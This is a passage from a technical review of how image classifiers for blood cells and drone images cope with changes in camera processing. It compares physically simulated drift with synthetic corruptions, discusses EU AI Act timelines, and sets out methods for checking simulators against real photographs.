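Such a table needs more than separate limits for each setting, because a slightly high black level and slightly strong denoising may each be harmless but could together hide the shape of a nucleus. Before it promises 80%, the company should therefore test random combinations within the permitted ranges and run the gradient search there too. It should use cells from new slides, since a limit chosen for one set of cells may not suit the next. The last row of the table is as important as the others, since this data model covers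 only the ISP.

### Legal requirements

Oala and colleagues note that makers of medical software already have to specify the limits of its use. Since May 2022, the EU regulation on in-vitro diagnostics, which covers blood tests, has required manufacturers to describe the limitations of their method in the instructions for use.

The EU's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions to declare the accuracy and how the provider measured it, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The article lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, so per-image attacks and painted patterns belong there, while drift fits better under robustness. The wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu calls for resilience to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and the accompanying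 recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, adds unexpected situations. A new lamp or a camera software update plausibly falls within this wording. The article does not prescribe gradient search or any other test, though it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. By October 2026 only one of the planned standards had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European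 Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Developers therefore have no official standard yet for how much robustness to a change of camera is enough.

The amendment may also exempt some image classifiers. AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, so a factory system that sorts scratched parts from unscratched ones would not be high-risk on that ground. For medical devices, the Commission may limit particular duties where device law already gives equal protection, so a company preparing a blood-cell classifier for 2028 cannot yet know which parts of the AI Act it will have to satisfy separately.

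## Does physical realism change which model is chosen?

A developer choosing the better of two models can use unrealistic test images, as long as the better model still scores higher on them. Oala and colleagues checked this by testing the same networks on physically faithful images and on post-hoc corruptions, and the two tests ranked the networks differently. They conclude that unfaithful images can lead a developer to the wrong model. But if the corruption ranking was the wrong one, the model it favored would have scored only about two percentage points lower, and the team had no photographs from another camera to check which ranking was right.

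### Twelve ways to train and twelve ways to test

Oala and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on blood cells processed by one of the twelve data models described earlier, then tested it on other cells processed by each of the twelve. Repeating this for every data model gave 144 results. The training and test processing match in 12 of them, and the other 132 measure drift.

Each result is an average from five-fold cross-validation. The team split the images into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. The grid for cells therefore needed 60 trained networks. All started from a network already trained on other pictures and went through 100 passes of the data with identical settings.

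The team did the same for the drone photographs with a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, here as car or background. Its score is the area where the true and predicted car regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network marks 100 pixels, 83 of them correctly, the score is 83/117 = 0.71.

Oala and colleagues then tested the same networks on Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions at severity 3 of 5, applied to images from each network's own training data model. They left out fog, frost, snow, spatter and motion blur, because these have no counterpart in a camera's processing. Ten corruptions remained: four kinds of noise, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, contrast, brightness, saturation and elastic stretching.

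| Task and score | Same processing as in training | Other processing | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, accuracy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cars, overlap | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Oala and colleagues report that corruptions lowered the scores more than thirteen times as much as processing drift for cells and more than four times as much for cars. The rounded figures for cars give a ratio of 22/6 = 3.7, though rounding could explain the difference. The ratio for cells is even less certain, because a drop from 0.82 to 0.80 could be anything from one to three points before rounding, so the true ratio could lie between about 9 and 27.

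The paper's appendix lists an average score for each training data model, and under corruptions these come to 0.61 for cells and 0.54 for cars, not 0.55 and 0.49. Including the uncorrupted images in the average would explain less than half of the gap. On either set of figures, corruptions reduce performance much more than processing drift does.

Some individual results differ from the averages. Most processing changes hardly affected the cell classifier, but it did much worse on test images made with Malvar demosaicing, the sharpening filter and median denoising. Car networks trained on images made with bilinear demosaicing and unsharp masking did badly on images made with Menon demosaicing and the sharpening filter, and vice versa. Changing a single step had a smaller effect. A car network trained on images made with bilinear demosaicing, the sharpening filter and median denoising scored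 0.70 on images processed the same way, 0.67 when only the demosaicing changed to Malvar, and 0.66 when it changed to Menon.

### How the rankings differed

The appendix also gives the full rankings. In this table, each row is a way of processing the training images, and the scores are averages over all the test conditions of each kind:

| Training images | Cells, processing | Cells, corruptions | Cars, processing | Cars, corruptions |
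|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, sharpening filter, median | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Bilinear, sharpening filter, Gaussian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Bilinear, unsharp masking, median | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Bilinear, unsharp masking, Gaussian | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Malvar, sharpening filter, median | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Malvar, sharpening filter, Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
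| Malvar, unsharp masking, median | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Malvar, unsharp masking, Gaussian | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Menon, sharpening filter, median | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Menon, sharpening filter, Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Menon, unsharp masking, median | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Menon, unsharp masking, Gaussian | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

For cells, the top three under processing drift and the top three under corruptions do not overlap. For cars, they share one, which combines bilinear demosaicing, the sharpening filter and Gaussian denoising.

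Spearman's rank correlation uses all twelve places instead of three. If d is the difference between a network's two places and n is the number of networks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n (n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The squared rank differences add up to 252 for cells, which gives ρ = 0.12, and to 218 for cars, which gives ρ = 0.24. The corruption ranking was therefore almost no guide to the processing ranking.

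Choosing the wrong model made little difference, though. A developer who chose the cell classifier with the best corruption score would have got 0.81 under processing drift, while the best available classifier scored 0.83. For cars, the result would have been 0.66 instead of 0.68. Choosing at random would also have given 0.81 and 0.66 on average, so the corruption scores did not help.

Ordinary held-out accuracy correlated more strongly with the processing ranking, at 0.62 for cells and 0.43 for cars. This is partly because the matching test condition is one of the twelve in the processing average. Even so, the cell classifier with the best held-out accuracy also reached 0.83 under processing drift.

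### Did realism cause the disagreement?

The two tests differed greatly in severity. One lowered the cell classifier's score by two points and the other by 27, and Dünkel and colleagues have shown that the strength of a single corruption can change a ranking. Oala and colleagues also ran the corruptions at levels 1 and 5, but did not calibrate any level to the size of the changes their data models make. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, matched the strength of their lens blurs to the flat blur before comparing rankings.

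Severity can also be matched by how much performance drops. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tests 44 models on corrupted versions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and on real photographs of the same pictures, shown on a screen or printed. It sorts the photographic conditions by the models' average accuracy: mild at 40% or above, severe from 20% to 40%, and extreme below 20%. It uses one set of images to assign the tiers and another to report results, so that chance errors on the first set do not carry over. Oala and colleagues could similarly have weakened each corruption until the networks' average score fell by two points.

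The tests also differed in which image properties they changed. The twelve data models keep brightness, white balance and colour correction fixed, while the corruptions alter brightness, contrast and saturation. The corruptions include elastic stretching and zoom blur, which have little to do with image processing, although Oala and colleagues meant to keep only corruptions related to it.

The car results show how the choice of test can affect a ranking. Averaged over six data models each, networks trained on images from the sharpening filter beat those trained on unsharp masking by five points under corruptions, but by only half a point under processing drift. They also took the first four places under each of the four kinds of noise. This is probably because the sharpening filter strongly amplifies noise, so these networks had already trained on grainy images. The cell classifiers show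 no such advantage, so this explanation is tentative. The twelve data models never change the amount of light or sensor noise, so the processing test could not give noise-tolerant networks an advantage. If the drone later flies at dusk, when images are noisier, the network chosen using the unrealistic corruption test may perform better.

Oala and colleagues also point out that, in the worst example from each test, processing drift changed the picture mainly in small areas, while the corruption changed it everywhere. They take the localized change as a sign of faithfulness, but a different white balance in a real camera would also change every pixel.

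Chance could also explain part of the disagreement. The published rankings have no error bars, and the cell classifiers span only four points from first to last under processing drift. If cross-validation tests each of the 940 images once, an accuracy of 0.80 has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. Comparing two networks on the same images usually gives a smaller error, but neighbours in the ranking are still hard to separate. The finding that the top threes for cells do not overlap is especially fragile, because the network that came first under processing drift came fourth under corruptions with the same rounded score, 0.62, as the third.

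The conclusion is also limited because every cell classifier was a ResNet18, so the experiment compares ways of preparing training images. Developers more often choose between different networks, which may differ by much more than four points. Müller and colleagues compared different networks in their lens tests and found weak agreement between rankings, but they also had no real photographs to show which ranking was right.

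The most serious gap is the lack of independent evidence of which ranking is correct. Oala and colleagues' argument requires the processing ranking to be correct, and establishing that would take photographs of labelled cells from a camera that played no part in either test. They released no such photographs, and since their data models copy no particular camera, the processing ranking may not hold for a real one.

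They acknowledge several of these limits. They consider a like-for-like comparison impossible because an unfaithful corruption corresponds to no particular camera setting. They pair some corruptions with data models by eye but warn that the pairing is not based on measurement. They limit their criticism to testing and model selection, since altered images have proven benefits in training. They argue that a test result is only as reliable as the cases behind it, so deciding where to use a model requires cases that represent real image processing.

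This defence is convincing for a laboratory that has to state how accurate its classifier will be after a software update, but less so for a developer who only needs to rank the candidate models. A like-for-like comparison is also possible for at least one effect, noise. A developer could make one test set by adding noise to the raw data before processing it, and another by adding noise of the same overall strength to the finished images. If the ranking of several different networks differed between the two sets, and did so again after retraining, the likely cause would be where in the pipeline the noise was added.

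### Models with the same held-out score

Retraining matters because two copies of one network can differ more than their held-out scores suggest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. The set of such models can be written as

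F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where R(f) is the model's expected loss on data like the training data, R_min is the lowest loss the procedure can reach, and ε is a small tolerance. The danger is that members of F* may behave very differently on other data, while held-out accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures that the training data make inevitable. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink. A network that uses the ink as a sign of cancer does better on held-out pictures with the same ink, so every well-trained copy will tend to use it, and every copy will fail when the ink is absent. In underspecification, the training data don't determine which features the network uses. That depends instead on incidental choices such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting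 values and the order of its training pictures.

To measure the effect, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, starting from one version pretrained on 300 million pictures and varying only the final stage of training. They tested the copies on corruptions at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

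| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (1.2) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Two copies of ResNet-50 trained from different random seeds typically differ in accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point on held-out images and by nearly three points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy under one corruption hardly predicted its accuracy on held-out images or under another corruption. Picking the copy that is most accurate on pixelated images would therefore not give a developer one that is more accurate on low-contrast images. Accuracy varied less between copies on ObjectNet's real photographs, so extreme corruptions may exaggerate how much the seed matters in deployment.

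D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on real images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on ordinary held-out images. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. The patients may also have differed between cameras, so the camera may not be the only cause.

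The seed could also affect the rankings in the twelve-by-twelve experiment. Oala and colleagues averaged five networks for each training data model, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. If the seed mattered as much for their cell classifier as it did for ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures, each average would still vary by 2.4/√5 ≈ 1.1 points, about as much as the gaps between neighbouring places. The 2.4-point figure comes from a different network, dataset and corruption, so this is only a rough estimate. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would show how much the ranking changes when the test stays the same, and only a larger disagreement between tests would be evidence about realism.

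Underspecification is also a reason to expect the type of test to matter. If many candidates tie on held-out accuracy, the next test determines which is chosen, and a test of tolerance to pixelation will favour different candidates from a test of demosaicing. The laboratory should therefore test the particular trained copy it intends to use, because another copy of the same network may have different weaknesses.

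### Does a realistic-looking test predict better?

Some recent evidence favours post-hoc corruptions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It tested each network on clear photographs altered by 15 common corruptions at severity 3, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across the networks, the average score under corruption correlated at 0.76 with the score on the real photographs. Each network's score under its worst corruption predicted its score on the real photographs slightly better than the average did.

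The results for single conditions were mixed:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The artificial snow does not look real to people, but it predicted the networks' scores well. Artificial frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. A corruption's resemblance to the real condition was therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Changing the brightness was a poor substitute for night, perhaps because it leaves out headlights, glare and sensor noise.

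The fog and night results of Agnihotri and colleagues are too weak to support their general conclusion that developers can rely on corruptions instead of collecting photographs in bad weather. The correlation of 0.76 also leaves over 40% of the variation in real scores unexplained, and it may be due largely to the range of networks tested. If new networks do much better than old ones on both corrupted and real images, the correlation will be high even if the test cannot separate the two best candidates. The two findings are compatible because Oala and colleagues compared networks with nearly equal scores, and corruptions may be good enough to rule out a weak network but useless for choosing among twelve versions of a ResNet18.

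*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, also found that effects with different physical causes can harm the same models. It compared 23 corruptions by how much each harmed every combination of model and dataset. The median rank correlation was 0.66 between corruptions of the same family and 0.51 between those of different families. The highest correlation for any pair, 0.94, was between haze, which arises in the air, and flare, which arises in the lens. They may both harm models by reducing contrast. These correlations reflect differences between datasets as well as between models, so they may overstate how well a model's rank under one corruption predicts its rank under another.

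### Average, worst case and expected use

Even a perfectly realistic test does not determine the choice, because developers can combine its results in different ways. Suppose that two classifiers have these accuracies under four imaging conditions:

| | Conditions 1–3 | Condition 4 | Plain average | Worst case | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.90 each | 0.60 | 0.825 | 0.60 | 0.885 |
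| Classifier B | 0.82 each | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Classifier A wins narrowly on the plain average, while B wins easily on the worst case. The last column assumes that condition 4 makes up 5% of use, so A scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885. In general, if a_i is the accuracy under condition i and w_i is that condition's share of use, the expected accuracy is

Σ_i w_i a_i

If w is the share of condition 4, A's expected accuracy is 0.90 − 0.30w, which falls below B's when w exceeds about 27%. A developer who knows only that the share is between 2% and 20% can therefore choose A based on expected accuracy.

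The plain average treats every condition as equally common, which here sets w at 25%, just below the point where B overtakes A. The average also depends on how many versions of a condition the test contains. If someone added a second condition on which A scored 0.60 and B 0.82, A's average would drop to 0.78, below B's, even though neither classifier nor its use had changed. The same problem affects the corruption scores in Oala and colleagues' experiment, where noise accounts for four of the ten corruptions. One of their cell classifiers, trained with bilinear demosaicing, the sharpening filter and Gaussian denoising, came first under Gaussian blur, zoom blur, contrast and elastic stretching, but last under two kinds of noise and eleventh overall.

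An average weighted by expected use can hide a serious failure. If condition 4 is the microscope in one of twenty laboratories, A still averages 0.885 even though that laboratory gets four wrong answers in ten. The developer could choose B, or license A to the other nineteen laboratories and exclude that microscope in the conditions of use. A fixed minimum, such as 0.80 in every permitted condition, would require the developer to make that decision before release.

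The worst-case score depends on which conditions are in the test, so adding one absurd setting could reverse the choice of classifier. The minimum of many noisy measurements also tends to be too low, so a developer should measure the worst condition again with new images before rejecting a classifier because of it.

Physical realism helps a developer weight test conditions by how common they are in use. A company can count how many of its customers have a particular camera and give that camera's data model the same share of the weight. Gaussian noise of severity 3 can't be weighted this way because it corresponds to no known exposure or sensor, so nobody can count how often it occurs. Oala and colleagues' twelve data models have no such shares either, so a company would first have to build data models of the cameras its customers own.

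## Do failures found in simulation occur in the real world?

Oala and colleagues had no photographs from a second camera, so they could not check which of their two rankings was right. Other researchers have made such checks by running the same models on simulated and real images of similar scenes. What the results mean depends on what a simulator is supposed to achieve. Someone who calls one realistic may be claiming any of three things:

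- Visual realism: its images look like photographs.
- Equal accuracy: a model scores the same on its images as on real ones.
- Predictive value: the conditions or models that do badly in simulation also do badly in reality.

To help choose a model, a simulated test only has to rank the models in the same order as real data would. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets the same minimum for synthetic faces, which need not reproduce the accuracy measured on real ones. A company that promises a customer 80% accuracy also needs the simulated accuracy to match the real accuracy.

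Visual realism does not guarantee that a simulator will predict how well models perform in the real world, or how they rank. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation models on a real robot in a laboratory and in a photorealistic simulation built from a 3D scan of the room. With the simulator's original settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Some models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along the virtual walls, but the real robot stopped when it hit a wall. Changing a few settings raised the correlation to 0.84. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, the simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order, down from nine. Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest correlation, so the improvement might be smaller in new rooms or with new models.

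*Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) points out that different errors can produce the same overall accuracy. A classifier might label 70 of 100 cells correctly in both simulated and real images but get different cells wrong. An engineer who studied the simulated failures would then learn little about the real ones.

### How 3DB works

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, describe a tool that searches for a classifier's failures in rendered scenes, and they tested its predictions on real objects. Like LychSim, 3DB renders complete 3D scenes. It uses Blender by default, and the work has five steps:

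1. The user collects 3D models of objects that the classifier should recognise, and environments to put them in.
2. The user chooses the controls, which are the properties to vary, such as the object's orientation, its size in the picture or the time of day. Controls can also alter the finished picture, so users can add ImageNet-C's corruptions.
3. A search policy determines which combinations of settings 3DB renders. The simplest policy tries every point on a grid.
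4. The user loads the classifier, and 3DB records its answer for every scene.
5. A dashboard displays the failures and breaks down accuracy by object and setting.

Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with objects from 16 ImageNet classes, placed at random positions and sizes in 20 environments. Average accuracy was a fifth as high on a grey pier as in a factory yard. They then rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. The network recognised it best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where real mugs are common but the background is cluttered.

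Some failures appeared only when two settings combined. The network was usually accurate on an orange at twofold zoom, but it failed at that zoom in one sunlit mountain scene. Averaging over all the backgrounds would have hidden this failure. The experiment cannot separate the effect of scenery from that of lighting, though, because each environment map supplies both.

Accuracy in simulation was often far from accuracy on photographs, even when Leclerc and colleagues rendered the objects in easy poses on a plain white background:

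| Object | Clean renderings (%) | ImageNet photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84.0 |
| Coffee mug | 13.4 | 42.0 |
| Hammer | 65.6 | 54.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82.0 |
| Lemon | 100.0 | 76.0 |
| Baseball | 100.0 | 66.0 |

Rendering faults may not explain all of this. The simulated bowl is a single bowl, while ImageNet contains many, usually in surroundings that help to identify them. The network's answer also depended on what an object contained. When Leclerc and colleagues filled the virtual mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, the answer changed with the liquid from 79% of the viewpoints. Whatever the causes, nobody could use these renderings to estimate how often the network recognises bowls in photographs.

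### The physical test of 3DB

Leclerc and colleagues tested in a studio whether the renderings could still have predictive value. They made a 3D copy of the room, matching its shapes and materials to reference pictures and its light to a detailed environment map. Some of the objects came from YCB, a research collection of household items with ready-made 3D models. The team bought and scanned the others. Scanners tend to record reflections as part of an object's colour, so the team adjusted the surfaces by hand.

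They varied each object's pose, location and orientation in simulation, then selected ten scenes per object, five that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five that it had got wrong. To recreate a scene, they put the real object roughly in place and used a phone app to lay a translucent copy of the rendering over the camera view. They moved the object until the two lined up, then photographed it with a handheld iPhone 12 Pro. They don't give the total number of photographs, but they name five objects when discussing the results (a bowl, a mug, a sandal, a hammer and a drill), which would make 50 photographs if they took one per scene.

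In 85% of cases, the network was right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Results tended to be more reliable for the bowl, mug and sandal than for the metal hammer and drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more precise surface models might raise agreement.

Half of the selected scenes were failures in simulation, so a simulator with no predictive value would have matched the photographs about 50% of the time. The 85% agreement is therefore good evidence that most of the failures were not artefacts of the rendering. With only 50 photographs, chance could shift the figure by about ten points either way.

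The test is less informative about dataset drift because Leclerc and colleagues varied the object's position but kept the room, lighting and phone the same. The result therefore supports 3DB's predictions about unusual viewpoints more than any predictions about new lamps, lenses or sensors. They also tested only one classifier on the photographs, so the test doesn't show whether 3DB would rank several classifiers correctly.

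### Failures that simulation misses

High agreement on a balanced selection of scenes can hide many missed failures. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 simulated scenes and wrong on 100, and that 85% of the results in each group hold in reality:

| | Right in reality | Wrong in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Right in simulation (900) | 765 | 135 |
| Wrong in simulation (100) | 15 | 85 |

The classifier fails in 220 real scenes, but the simulation predicted only 85 (39%) of those failures. Most of the failures come from the large group of scenes that seemed safe in simulation.

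*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) measured missed failures on a small rover that steers by camera. The researchers used simulation to look for changes to the camera image that would make the rover leave its course, then tried 60 of them on the real rover. They chose 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not. Each change ran twice in simulation and once in reality, which gave 120 comparisons:

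| | Real rover failed | Real rover stayed on course |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 58 | 3 |
| Stayed on course in simulation | 28 | 31 |

Of the 61 failures predicted in simulation, 58 also happened in the real world, a precision of 95%. The simulation predicted 58 of the 86 real failures, a recall of 67%. Of the 59 simulated runs that stayed on course, 28 (47%) corresponded to a real failure, so passing in simulation was weak evidence of safety. These rates may not apply to microscope images, because steering errors can build up as a vehicle moves, while a cell classifier treats each image separately.

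*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared simulated and physical tests of three self-driving models and found that results carried over to the physical tests for nearly 60% of the test configurations. Image corruptions caused more failures in the physical tests than in simulation, and the failures tended to be more severe, while adversarial attacks worked less well. DAVE-2 had the fewest corruption failures in both settings, so an engineer could have used the simulation to choose it but would have underestimated how often it fails on corrupted images.

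### Evidence from 204 ImageNet models

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found little connection between robustness to artificial changes and robustness to natural ones. The study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some with altered images and others with unaltered photographs from new collections.

Accurate models tend to do well on every test, which can make two tests appear to agree. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how much better a model does on shifted images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They call this effective robustness:

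ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a model with standard accuracy x. If ordinary models that score 75% on the standard set score 63% on the shifted one, a model that scores 75% and 66% has an effective robustness of three percentage points.

The main natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Robustness to corruptions explained only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Other natural datasets led to similar conclusions.

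A developer wants the model with the highest accuracy on the new images, which may not be the one with the highest effective robustness. But among ordinary models, standard accuracy already predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. The corruption test could improve that prediction only by explaining the remaining variation, and it explained very little of it.

This result does not directly count against physically based simulation. All the synthetic changes altered existing pictures, and none modelled a particular lens, sensor or lamp. The natural collections also differed from ImageNet in what people had photographed and how they had selected the pictures, and even a perfect camera simulator could not predict the effect of different objects and scenes. Taori and colleagues say their averages do not rule out a link between a specific synthetic change and a specific natural one.

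Robustness to synthetic changes carried over to real ones in one case where the two were similar. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which alter pixels very slightly, did 6.7 points better than expected on a test that uses small differences between neighbouring video frames, though ordinary networks were still more accurate on that test. Brightness and Gaussian blur predicted performance on new photographs better than many other corruptions did, but training on them did not make networks substantially more robust to those photographs.

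Simulation has to pass the same test, because even a physically detailed simulator is of little use for choosing models if its ranking adds no information beyond ordinary held-out accuracy. The 3DB experiment used only one classifier, so it cannot establish this. Agnihotri and colleagues compared many networks and found a correlation of 0.76 between scores on corrupted images and scores in real bad weather. This does not settle the objection from Taori and colleagues, because the correlation uses raw scores rather than effective robustness, and the earlier doubt about the range of networks remains. Their real photographs do isolate the weather better, since they show streets similar to those in the clear pictures.

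### Newer comparisons of rankings

*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results from two tests with drone images. The synthetic images came from generative models, not a physical simulation. The first test compared how well four models detected road debris in 76 real and 200 synthetic images. All of them scored lower on the synthetic images, but their order stayed the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of both sets, while the order of the other three was uncertain. On real images, Gemini had an F1 score of 0.74 and the runner-up 0.54, a gap large enough that even a rough test could identify the best model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed objects and false alarms.

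In the second test, four detectors looked for vehicles and pedestrians, and the best detector on real images came last on synthetic ones. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100:

| Detector | Real images | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 |

The real images came from a general collection of drone pictures, while the synthetic ones showed scenes such as water rescues and illegal parking, so the difference in scenes, as well as the image generator, may have caused the reversal. The scores on the real images were also close together, and Zhi and colleagues calculated no margins of error for this test.

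Simulated and real results can agree much more closely. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for robot-control models with results from 752 real trials of picking up objects, taken from a separate project, and found a rank correlation of 0.98. For opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials, the correlations were positive but less certain. These tasks depend on grasping as well as seeing, so the results are only indirect evidence about simulated cameras.

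### How to check a simulator

Simulated tests alone cannot show how well a simulator's results predict real-world performance. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a network learned to tell synthetic images from real ones with very high confidence. A classifier could use the same differences to label synthetic images correctly and real ones wrongly, and a developer who tested it only on synthetic images would not notice. The paper's experiments confirmed that such classifiers exist, although in practice errors on synthetic and real images were somewhat predictive of each other.

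A proper check needs real photographs that played no part in building the simulator. A blood-cell laboratory could proceed as follows:

1. Calibrate the simulator with photographs taken in perfect focus at three lamp levels, then leave its settings alone.
2. Simulate new conditions, such as dimmer light combined with slight defocus. Write down the predicted order of the candidate classifiers and the conditions in which each should fall below the required accuracy.
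3. Photograph labelled cells under those conditions, including some in which the simulation predicted no failure.
4. Repeat part of the photography to measure how much two real sets differ.
5. Report the rank correlation between simulated and real results, and the share of real failures that the simulation missed.

Photographing only the predicted failures would expose the simulation's false alarms but not the failures it missed. If the laboratory photographs 60 randomly chosen conditions that passed in simulation and finds no failures, the failure rate among such conditions is below about 5% with 95% confidence. The laboratory should keep the framing and metering constant, since changes in either can affect the results on their own. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found that simulated robot tests predicted real results better when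 they copied the real experimental conditions more closely.

The repeated photographs provide a realistic target, because even a perfect simulator could not match one real set more closely than another real set does. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) includes this kind of baseline. Its method also avoids recreating each scene exactly. For every traffic cone in one set of images, a program finds cones with similar surroundings in the other set, then compares how accurately a detector locates the original cone and its matches.

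Rank correlation has the same weakness as Kendall's coefficient in the lens tests, because it ignores how much accuracy would be lost if the order were wrong. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure that accounts for this loss, called mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it by taking, for each model, the largest real difference in score between that model and any other that the simulation puts in the wrong order relative to it. These differences are then averaged over all the models.

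Zhi and colleagues' four detectors show how the measures can differ. The rank correlation between their real and synthetic scores is −0.2, which suggests that the synthetic test is useless. But the mean maximum rank violation is only 1.8 points. This is the average of each detector's largest real difference from any detector it is misranked against (2.20 points for Faster R-CNN, 1.32 for RF-DETR, 1.46 for YOLO11m and 2.20 for YOLOv8m). A developer who followed the synthetic ranking and chose RF-DETR would lose 1.3 points of real average precision.

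None of these studies carried out the whole procedure for changes to a camera or its lighting. Leclerc and colleagues made their predictions before taking the photographs and reported how often simulated successes failed in reality, but they did not compare classifiers. Kadian and colleagues compared nine models but also used the real results to tune the simulator. The rover experiment measured missed failures for artificial changes to the image, not for a new lens or lamp.

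Other checks compare only appearance. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, lists the usual measures, such as peak signal-to-noise ratio and structural similarity, which compare brightness, contrast and detail. The DiffPhysCam checks described earlier are also of this kind, since they measured blur widths, colours and pixel errors. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) instead pairs real and synthetic rocks in images of lunar terrain and compares how well a detector handles the two rocks in each pair. This is worth the extra work because, as Elmquist and colleagues explain, two images can differ in many pixels and still produce the same detection. Small differences can also change a model's output, as with ALIGN's collapse under minimal noise.

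## Does training on or matching to simulated drift help?

A developer can use simulation to find where a classifier is weak and real photographs to confirm it. The developer can then give each site a model trained to suit its camera, train one model on the simulated conditions, or keep the model and change the camera's processing or settings. All three can raise the score on a simulated test, but fewer experiments have checked whether they help with drift that nobody simulated.

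### A different model for each site

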